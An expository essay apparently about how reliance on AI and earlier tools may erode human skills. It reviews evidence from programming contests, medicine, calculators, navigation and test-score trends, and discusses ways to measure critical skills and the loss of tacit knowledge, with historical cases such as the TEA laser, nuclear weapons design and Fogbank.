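Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces improved more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation. He found no clear slowdown among users who reached two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. In one of these contests,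 recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards AI scored somewhat higher.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds let through people who had practised with AI and kept out those who had let it do the work for them. If so, unaided tests would be a good way to find skilled people, but this would not show that the tests produced more of them. A society short of experts needs tests that change how people practise. Chess is a more hopeful precedent. Players train with computers far stronger than they are but are not allowed to use them in contests, and Yao cites research in which such training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year.

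Staged access is the idea that learners should get more help from AI as they become able to judge it. Tsim and colleagues propose setting the amount of help task by task in medical training. AI would do some tasks outright and support the trainee's own reasoning in others, while the trainee would learn the most sensitive ones only from human experts. The researchers have not tested the scheme. It depends on trainees knowing their own limits, but in a study the researchers cite, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

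It is not obvious whether beginners should first work with AI or without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) discusses a trial in which law students used AI early on to pull legal sources together in a memo. The researchers had expected this to weaken the students' understanding, but these students did better than the control group on a later task that neither group could use AI for. When everyone then used AI to revise their work, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. That could be partly a statistical effect, since unusually good or bad first attempts tend to be followed by more average ones.

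Schools could also make AI slightly harder to use. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed, though they may have been struggling already. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites work in which deliberate obstacles made people less likely to accept AI's recommendations uncritically, but users liked those systems less. Students who dislike a school's AI tool can easily switch to a free chatbot on their phones.

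Simulation and apprenticeship address the loss of practice more directly, but there seem to be no trials of either as a remedy for the effects of AI. A simulator can give trainees cases that AI would otherwise handle, including rare failures, and nobody gets hurt when they make mistakes. The trainees Beane studied relied on simulators but also needed time with real patients. An apprenticeship provides real work and an expert to correct it. However, the employer must give the beginner tasks that AI could do faster and pay a senior colleague to supervise, knowing that the beginner may later leave for a competitor.

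Schools can probably protect the basics with unaided exams and AI tutors that withhold answers. Deep expertise is harder to protect because it takes years to develop and people acquire most of it at work. The longest of these randomised trials lasted three months, so nobody has yet measured what happens to people who use AI from their first day in a profession.

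## Past fears about new tools and the case that offloading is harmless

Optimists about AI think unaided performance is an odd thing to worry about. Nobody judges a surveyor by how well she measures a field without instruments, and patients care about how well a doctor performs with her equipment. Skills also take time to learn and keep up, and people could spend that time on harder work. Every specialist makes this trade. A heart surgeon who can't grow wheat or mend his car is not enfeebled, because other people can do these things for him.

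The colonoscopy figures show how strong this argument can be. In the less favourable of the two randomised trials, detection software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma by 8.8 percentage points. The Polish doctors' unaided rate fell by 6 points. If both figures held at the same clinic, the software would have to be unavailable for about 60% of colonoscopies before patients did worse overall than if the clinic had never bought it. Losing the software for a month every year would still leave patients much better off. But this calculation leaves out trainees who never learn to work without the software, and failures that affect every clinic at once.

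### Minds that include their tools

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) provides the best-known philosophical support for this view. One of its examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button to rotate it on screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers propose as a general rule that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

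Clark and Chalmers's main example is a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Someone could take his notebook away, but Inga could also get drunk and forget the address. To them, it matters more that the information is usually there when he needs it.

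If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, testing him without it is like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off, and we would learn little about how competent he normally is. But the comparison also makes dependence look more serious. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence just as removing part of the brain would. Brain injuries mostly happen to one person at a time, whereas an outage at one AI company could take the "notebook" from millions of people on the same day.

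Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook, he can access it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would lack several of these features for most people, but they allowed that a spouse, an accountant or a collaborator could play the notebook's role.

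Clark applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 essay in *Nature Communications*, where he described building hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature. He has also considered whether an AI could itself have an extended mind. Smart, Clowes and Clark built a chatbot for *ChatGPT, extended* (2025) that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that the chatbot does not qualify as an extended system.

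A person using a chatbot fits the four features only partly. The chatbot is nearly always available, and many users accept its answers without checking, but unlike Otto, they did not record the answers themselves. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for creative work of this kind, which they place between work that a person directs from within and ordinary extended thinking.

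### Experiments on saving and forgetting

Offloading one thing can help people learn another. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, had 20 students study a list of ten words on a computer, then either save the file or close it without saving before studying a second list. The students recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they had not. Knowing they could look at the first list again seems to have freed them to concentrate on the second. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, repeated the experiment with printed lists that students either saved in a folder or shredded. Their 50 students remembered about 18% more words from the second list after saving the first than after shredding it.

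The benefit depended on trust in the tool. In another of Stone and Storm's experiments, some students got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a saved file. They recalled 35% of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. Saving a list of only two words did not help either, presumably because students could easily remember both. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, cites work in which saving a list improved performance on an unrelated task. It also describes a "spillover" effect, in which people who set reminders for their most important tasks had more memory to spare for the others.

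However, people tend not to learn what they offload. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked 172 students to copy arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet. Half had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to look back at the original, so they looked less often and relied more on memory. This group did worse at the copying but better on a surprise memory test afterwards. In a later experiment, students who had to offload as much as possible could avoid almost all the memory loss if they knew a test was coming.

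A habit of offloading may therefore do little harm to someone who is trying to learn. But these were short laboratory tasks with words and pictures, so they can't show what happens to a skill that someone has stopped using for years. The evidence from earlier technologies covers longer periods, though the measurements aren't always better.

### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who presents his invention of writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king predicts the opposite. He says that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory and will read many things without being taught, so they will seem wise when they are not. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

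Nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread. The king was probably right in a narrow sense, since people who own books have little reason to memorise long poems. But writing also let societies keep far more knowledge than anyone could remember. It preserved the king's complaint, which we know only because Plato wrote it down, and knowledge that nobody had thought about for generations.

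Despite that irony, the king could have been right that writing weakens memory, even if he overestimated how much that mattered. Even Socrates allows that a writer may store up reminders for the forgetfulness of old age, much as Otto does. The king also worried that people would seem wise without being so, which is closer to present concerns about AI. It resembles the "illusion of competence" that Autor warned young professionals about.

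### Calculators

Many people feared that children who used calculators would not learn arithmetic. Some teachers thought the skill was out of date, a view expressed in the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' *Let's Abolish Pencil-and-Paper Arithmetic*. Researchers tested the effects of calculators far more thoroughly than those of writing. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses that together cover 133 studies. The table gives the average advantage, in standard deviations, of pupils who had used calculators in lessons.

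| What the researchers tested | 79 studies, 1969 to 1983 | 54 later studies, up to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation without a calculator | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation with a calculator | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

Calculators did not harm unaided arithmetic overall, but in the older meta-analysis, nine- and ten-year-olds who had used calculators did 0.15 standard deviations worse when tested without them. In international test results from 2007, ten-year-olds also did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely, while fourteen-year-olds did better in those countries than in countries that banned calculators. This is weak evidence because countries' schools differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that children should learn the basics first.

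How teachers used calculators also mattered. In one English project, teachers taught primary pupils to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to judge when a calculator would help. These pupils understood arithmetic better than a control group, were more fluent at it, and used calculators less.

Most of these studies tested pupils straight after the lessons, and *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) had too little data to establish whether pupils kept their skills or could apply them elsewhere. The pupils were also still learning arithmetic at school, so their results can't show what would happen to children who never learned it because a machine always did it for them. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, pupils who can't quickly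 recall number facts may have difficulty with harder mathematics later.

### Internet search

People feared that search engines would make them stop remembering things they could look up. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner asked people to type 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them afterwards than those who believed it would save them. This was true whether or not the researchers had told them to try to remember. In another of their experiments, people remembered where to find information better than they remembered the information itself.

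Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Sparrow and her colleagues also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, which slowed them down when naming the colour of computer-related words. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce this effect when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reports another failed attempt. The memory result has more support. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a later study in which people remembered word lists less accurately when they expected to have a stored copy.

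Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined the research on search and memory and found that people who already knew more were less affected, which is more reassuring for experts than for beginners. None of these experiments tested the larger fear that years of searching would leave people knowing less overall, and people may just remember different things instead.

### Satellite navigation

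Satellite navigation is harder to square with the view that offloading is harmless. Drivers who follow instructions can reach their destination without learning the route, so critics predicted that they would become worse at finding their own way. Grinschgl and colleagues mention research in which people recognised scenes less well after using navigation systems.

The longest-running evidence comes from Dahmani and Bohbot's 2020 study of 50 regular drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used it most in the meantime had declined most. Heavy users did not seem to have started using it because they thought they had a poor sense of direction. But 13 people is a very small sample, and something else about heavy users could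 explain the decline.

Satellite navigation has done most drivers little practical harm. The devices usually work, and getting lost usually just makes a driver late. Ships' officers face greater risks, which is why some navies still teach celestial navigation. If further studies confirmed the decline in spatial memory, satellite navigation would be an example of offloading that weakens an ability but rarely causes harm.

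### When offloading did little harm

Offloading has been safest when the tool was reliable, people did not need the lost skill for anything else, and they could notice the tool's mistakes.

A reliable tool has to be both available and correct. In Stone and Storm's experiment, students whose files would not open stopped relying on them and lost only the benefit of saving. They could adjust because they saw an error message. A tool that gives wrong answers without warning is more dangerous, since its users have no reason to change their habits.

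It is often hard to tell whether people will need a skill for another task. Most adults can forget long division without trouble, but a child who doesn't know her times tables may struggle with algebra. Bainbridge argued that process plant operators had learned how to supervise the computers by running the plant by hand, which looked unnecessary once computers could do it.

Noticing mistakes can take much less skill than doing the work. A pupil who knows that 49 times 21 is about 1,000 will see that 10,290 is wrong, even if she can't work out the exact answer in her head. Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching this kind of estimation alongside calculators.

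In one version of Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto has mistakenly written 51st Street in his notebook, and he walks there without hesitation. This points to a problem with treating the extended mind as a reason not to worry. The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically, and someone who does that won't catch its errors. As a tool becomes more like a part of the mind, its user's safety depends more on the tool being right.

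### Whether AI is different

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that earlier tools often reorganised people's thinking without weakening it. They think generative AI poses a new problem because it also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. Earlier technologies left people to interpret the results. A search engine, for example, returns a list of pages, and the reader decides which to trust. A chatbot can search, select, summarise and present in a single step, so its user has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Gutoreva and colleagues fear that people will lose the ability to evaluate claims for themselves, and that it may become too hard to regain. Their work is a position paper and does not measure any such loss.

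Optimists can answer that people have always delegated judgement. Patients rely on doctors to interpret their scans, and Clark and Chalmers were willing to count an accountant as part of a client's mind. Doctors also make mistakes, so an AI that makes fewer would be the better choice for any one patient. But doctors still have the skill when patients rely on them, whereas if doctors rely on AI in the same way, eventually no person may have it.

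The two sides also disagree about how easily people can check AI's work. Estimating the product of two numbers is far easier than calculating it, but judging a diagnosis or a legal argument takes much of the skill needed to produce one. Optimists point out that some of AI's work is easy to check. A programmer can run tests on code, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. But these checks catch only some mistakes. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation nobody thought to test, and a real case may not support the argument.

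People who have the skill to notice errors may still not use it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Judgement also differs from long division because people need it for almost everything, including deciding when to trust an AI. But people can use AI without giving up judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot about her taxes still makes plenty of decisions at work and at home. AI can even give people more practice, since a lawyer who gets several drafts has to choose between them. That may be partly why the senior patent lawyers got better at reviewing drafts unaided.

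The pessimists' case is strongest for beginners, who may hand over judgement before they have developed any. The calculator studies suggest that good teaching can prevent much of the harm. Gutoreva and colleagues take a similar view of AI, blaming deskilling on unstructured delegation. They want AI systems to justify their answers, indicate uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. But hardly any of the trainee doctors whom Tsim and colleagues describe had been taught how to use AI, whereas the English pupils who did well with calculators had teachers who showed them when to use one.

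## Measuring competence, from adult test scores to unaided trials

Governments already measure how well their populations perform without AI by testing samples of children and adults in reading and problem solving every few years. Scores have fallen in many countries, but much of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. A country's average reading score is also little evidence of whether anyone there has a specialist skill, such as restarting a power grid after a total blackout.

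### Test scores for adults and children

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests literacy and numeracy in people aged 16 to 65. About 160,000 adults in 31 countries took part in the 2023 survey, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024).

The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares results from the 27 countries that took part in both cycles of the survey, the first of which ran between 2011 and 2017. Literacy scores fell in 11 of them and rose in two, Finland and Denmark. The largest falls were 31 points in Poland, 28 in Lithuania, 23 in South Korea and 21 in New Zealand, on a scale where each level of proficiency spans about 50 points. Numeracy scores rose in eight countries and fell in seven.

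The weakest adults generally lost the most. The gap in literacy between the top and bottom tenths widened in 17 countries, and people who had not finished secondary school did worse almost everywhere. In nearly half the countries, older adults scored over 20 points lower in literacy than people born in the same years had scored in the first cycle. Lack of practice may have contributed, but so may ageing.

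PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The OECD (2026) reports that average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. Students of that age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. Science scores fell by only 7 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Reading scores fell by roughly 60 points in Iceland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Norway, but rose by 34 in Türkiye.

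Low achievers' scores fell more than high achievers' over the decade in both reading and mathematics. Between 2022 and 2025, however, reading scores fell 20 points among students from well-off families and only 4 points among those from disadvantaged families.

One of the United States' National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests has used many of the same questions since the 1970s. On it, 13-year-olds lost 15 points in mathematics and 7 in reading between 2012 and 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026). They had gained 21 points in mathematics between 1978 and 2012, according to Carrillo's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026). Nine-year-olds are doing better and gained 4 points in both subjects in the latest round, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term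 Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026).

Students at the end of high school take a different NAEP test, and their average reading score in 2024 was 3 points lower than in 2019 and 10 points lower than in 1992, according to the Chicago Defender's *Nation’s Report Card Shows Drop in Reading, Math, and Science Scores*. Scores fell after 2019 for all but the strongest students.

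### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Intelligence tests provide a longer record. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. More recently, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, looked for the cause of the reversal in the Norwegian military test scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose until the cohorts of the mid-1970s and then declined. Some people had blamed the decline on immigration, or on less able parents having larger families. Both explanations rely on a change in the mix of families that children come from, so neither would explain why brothers score differently.

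Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore compared brothers born in different years, allowing for birth order because younger brothers tend to score slightly lower anyway. The differences between brothers were enough to account for both the rise and the fall. So the cause must be something that changed over time within families, such as schooling, health or how children spent their days, but the design can't identify which. AI chatbots can't be the cause, because the youngest of these men took the test more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

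American results are mixed. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analysed the test scores of about 394,000 adults from 2006 to 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, visual patterns, and letter and number series, but rose for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. If people had simply become less intelligent, all of these scores should have fallen. People may have been practising different skills, or the kind of person who takes a free online test may have changed.

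### What could explain the falls

About half of PISA's 28-point fall in reading, and 13 of the 22 points in mathematics, had happened by the 2022 round, and ChatGPT didn't come out until that November. Reading scores had been falling since about 2012. The adult survey finished in 2023, too early to detect much effect of chatbots.

The later falls are harder to interpret. Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, reports that reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, the largest fall between any two rounds of PISA. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that by then 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who said they used AI to draft text for assignments scored lower than those who said they did not, but weaker students may be more inclined to have AI write for them.

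Other results suggest that any effect of chatbots has been limited so far. Average science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025. In the United States, 13-year-olds' NAEP scores did not change significantly between the 2023 and 2025 rounds, and nine-year-olds' scores improved. The other causes could still be masking a small effect.

School closures during the pandemic probably did some harm. The American nine-year-olds who improved were about four when the pandemic began, so they missed little school, whereas the 13-year-olds were in second or third grade. But the length of closures does not predict how much countries' scores fell. Schools in Colombia and Costa Rica closed for around 20 weeks in the first half of 2020, while Sweden's stayed open. Reading scores later fell by about 9 points in Colombia and 21 in Sweden, and did not change significantly in Costa Rica.

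Changes in reading habits fit the details better. Between 2018 and 2022, PISA students' success rates fell most on long texts and on questions that required them to evaluate what they had read, and least on questions that required only a single piece of information. In the United States, the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun every day fell from 35% in 1984 to 14% in 2025. If people read fewer long texts, they will probably become worse at reading them, with or without AI.

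Phones may be one reason teenagers read less, but the evidence is mostly correlational. The share of students who used social media for over an hour a day grew by nearly six percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to Cormann. Schools have changed too. Teachers told the OECD that they spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018, and pupils have missed more school since the pandemic.

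Migration and ageing explain part of the fall in adults' scores in some countries. If Austria's population had kept the same mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds, its literacy score would have fallen by 5.6 points rather than 11.9. In most countries, adjusting for these changes makes a modest difference. The OECD also found that changes in the make-up of the student body do not explain the overall decline in PISA scores.

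People may also be trying less hard. The share of students who answered PISA's simplest reading questions quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025 (9% by another OECD count). Students also reported making less effort. But students don't seem to have tired more easily. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that in most countries, scores fell at least as much among students who took the reading test first as among those who took it in the second hour.

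Low effort can distort test scores, and it may explain part of the 31-point fall in Poland's literacy score. In *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?*, Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026) examined how Polish adults had answered the literacy questions. Very rapid responses rose from 0.4% to 6.2% between the two surveys, and unanswered questions from 5.6% to 14.2%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Scores also varied with the interviewer, even within the same town or district. Careless interviewers, careless respondents or both may have lowered the scores, but Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś can't say how much of the fall this explains.

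Finally, the adult survey moved from laptops and paper to tablets and now includes more digital texts, although the OECD kept many of the old questions so it could compare results. These changes can't explain the fall among American 13-year-olds, who still take their long-term test with pencil and paper. The OECD concludes that many small causes combined to lower reading scores. That seems right, and most of those causes have little to do with AI.

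### What averages and output can hide

Even a perfect measure of average literacy would reveal little about a society's most critical skills. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 know how to restart its power grid. The adult survey tests about 5,000 people per country, so its sample would include an average of 0.5 of these specialists. All 5,000 could retire without noticeably changing the national score. The average could also fall by 30 points while the specialists remained just as skilled.

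Test scores affect how many people could train as specialists. The share of 15-year-olds at the highest levels fell by about two percentage points in both reading and mathematics between 2015 and 2025, and did not change in science. A two-point fall is large relative to the small share of students who reach those levels (7% in science). But ability is not the only limit, since almost half of the top performers in science don't expect to be working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at age 30.

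Managers usually measure output instead, which can rise while unaided performance falls. Suppose engineers at a water company use AI to diagnose faults in pumps, and check its answers before sending out a repair crew. Over three years the software improves and the engineers get less practice. The company's results might look like this:

| For every 1,000 faults | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses by the software | 100 | 60 |
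| Of these, caught by the engineers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnoses that reach the repair crew | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnoses if the engineers worked alone | 200 | 350 |

The engineers now catch a third of the software's errors, down from half, and would do much worse if the software failed. But the company sees fewer mistakes and concludes that all is well. Similarly, the Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot scored higher in practice but lower on the exam.

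Managers could also ask people whether skills are declining. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 510 training and human resources leaders at large companies. Just over half said AI was degrading skills such as communication and collaboration. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which half of just over 70 senior executives said critical skills were eroding in their organisations.

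These surveys record what managers believe, and neither tested any workers. A training company and a consultancy conducted them, and both could gain business if managers are worried. Managers may notice real problems before anyone measures them, but they may also blame AI for poor work that has always been common.

Workers' own judgements may be no better. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and academic staff at a German institute four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. Only 47.8% solved the hardest one, but the share of answers that people believed to be correct was about 35 percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because each round of the study had only 21 to 36 people, and the questionnaire asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they believed their answers were correct.

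### Better measures of critical skills

A more useful set of indicators would come from testing whether people could still do the tasks a society can't do without, such as restoring water supplies or running an intensive care unit, with measures suited to each ability.

| Measure | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without the tool | Whether people can do the task themselves | They may prepare specially, or not try |
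| Planted errors | Whether supervisors notice mistakes | They may learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Number and ages of practitioners | Whether enough people will have the skill in future | A licence does not prove current ability |
| Time to restore service by hand | Whether an organisation can cope without its automation | Managers may pick their best crew and a quiet day |
| Rebuilding a part from records | Whether written knowledge is enough | The part may be unusually easy |

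Trials without the tool are the most direct measure of deskilling. The colonoscopy studies came close, but they covered only a few dozen doctors. A national trial would need a representative sample, repeated tests at short notice, cases of equal difficulty and a comparison group that uses the tool less. For dangerous work, it would use a simulator, as airlines do to check pilots' proficiency.

The Polish survey is a warning for such trials, because people who have nothing to gain from a test may hurry through it, and a low score could then reflect boredom. When the stakes are high, people may practise for weeks beforehand and do much better than they would in a real emergency. Retesting people after a few days of practice would help show how serious a loss is. If performance recovers quickly, the organisation may need only a refresher course.

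David Martin of Boston Consulting Group suggests a simpler version, in which workers take a week off from AI every quarter to show that they can still do their jobs without it. The week would give them some practice, but it would be a much better test if someone else compared the quality of their work with the previous quarter's.

Planted errors test how well people supervise an AI, which a trial without the tool can miss. Airports test screeners this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A company could do the same with AI-written code or medical notes, as long as someone removed any planted errors the reviewers missed. The share of planted errors caught is more informative than the total number of errors caught, which may fall simply because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

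Counting practitioners is the cheapest measure and can give years of warning. If a country has 2,000 qualified specialists, half of whom will retire within ten years, and trains 30 new ones a year, it will have about 1,300 a decade from now. The count should include only people who have done the work recently, because a register of licences may list many who have not practised for years.

Timing a manual restoration of service tests a whole organisation, including its equipment and chain of command. A water company, for example, could switch part of its network to manual control and record how long the staff on duty took to restore normal pressure. The drill would show whether the valves still turn and whether staff can find the keys. It would cost money and might interrupt the supply, so companies have good reason to avoid it or make it easy.

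Rebuilding a part from records is the hardest test. Assessors would choose a component and give the drawings and instructions to competent engineers who had never made it. They would record whether the part worked, how long the work took and how often the engineers had to ask someone who had made it. Each question the engineers asked would point to knowledge missing from the records.

Combining all these results into a single score would be a mistake, because an average would hide weaknesses. A large supply of young engineers, for example, does not make up for missing drawings. Each measure also needs a minimum standard, agreed in advance. A fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 65% may be tolerable for a task where mistakes do little harm, but not for one where they kill people.

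The measurements also have to start early and continue. Anderson notes in *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* that the US Department of Education did not fund the long-term test for 17-year-olds in 2025, and Carrillo reports that younger students won't take theirs again until 2033. A gap like that would be worse for a specialist skill. If the first trial takes place after the people who learned without AI have retired, there will be no earlier results to compare it with.

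## Knowledge that cannot be written down and experts who retire

A retiring expert can leave behind manuals, drawings and recorded interviews, but her successors may still be unable to do her work if none of them learned her tacit knowledge by working beside her. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to rediscover what she knew, and on whether AI can now help.

### Why instructions are not enough

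The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. A cyclist keeps her balance by steering in the direction she is falling. There is a formula for how sharply she must turn, but few cyclists know it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi also described a light-bulb machine in Hungary that failed for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. He thought crafts could pass only from master to apprentice, so a craft that nobody practised for a generation would be lost.

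The sociologist Harry Collins found similar problems in modern physics when he followed the spread of a new gas laser, announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970 (*The TEA Set*, Collins 1974). The laser was not especially complicated, and someone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. In 1971 Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Several had tried to build it from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

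Secrecy was partly to blame: some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, because the visitors were competitors. But even the most open scientists could not have told visitors everything, since they did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor, which a visitor to a working laser would have seen held up on a metal frame close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally have put it on the bench, and the longer wire this required would have stopped the laser from working.

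Scientists also worked hard on details that did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes but could not machine the metal accurately enough. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly by hand and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins accepted that somebody might one day build the laser from published sources, and the sources did improve. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements.

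Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has noticed that it matters. Collins (2001) defines the term to include both knowledge that people cannot put into words and knowledge that they could but have not. An engineer can add the length of a wire to the manual once she knows it is important, but she can't write down a cyclist's sense of balance. Scientists still disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about Russian measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories had failed to reproduce, called its significance "moot".

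### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that the common belief that the atomic bomb cannot be uninvented is partly wrong. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, expected the main difficulty to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

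If designers of nuclear weapons rely on tacit knowledge, they can pass it on only by working with their successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing the weapons and trained no new designers, the weapons would become uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". The documents and knowledge of the physics would survive, but a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work, which would be slower and less certain than copying it.

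The best-known objection comes from the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown last country to get the bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They began in 1964 by reading in a university library and submitted a design after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer later told them that it would have exploded with about the same force as the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus concludes that countries lack the nuclear material rather than the know-how.

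The experiment is strong evidence that capable people can recover a basic design without meeting anyone who has made one. But nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test the engineering skill that Los Alamos had turned out to need. When the physicists wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and experienced designers calculated the result and sent it back. A world without designers could not provide that help. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which people would still know however much design knowledge was lost.

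Others object that weapons laboratories can maintain their expertise by changing how they work. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, but its laboratories kept designers busy refurbishing old weapons. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, describes how the laboratories re-established confidence in their expertise after testing ended. These changes make uninvention less likely, but they do not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose argument applies only if designers stop work and nobody replaces them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of permanent disarmament, alongside changes to materials, institutions and governance. On that view, a country that lost its designers could still regain the ability to build weapons if it kept everything else.

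### Fogbank

The United States stopped making Fogbank, the code name for a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, for so long that it had trouble starting again. A plant in Tennessee made the material in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and was then demolished, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the weapons, began a programme to extend the life of a submarine warhead and needed more Fogbank. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

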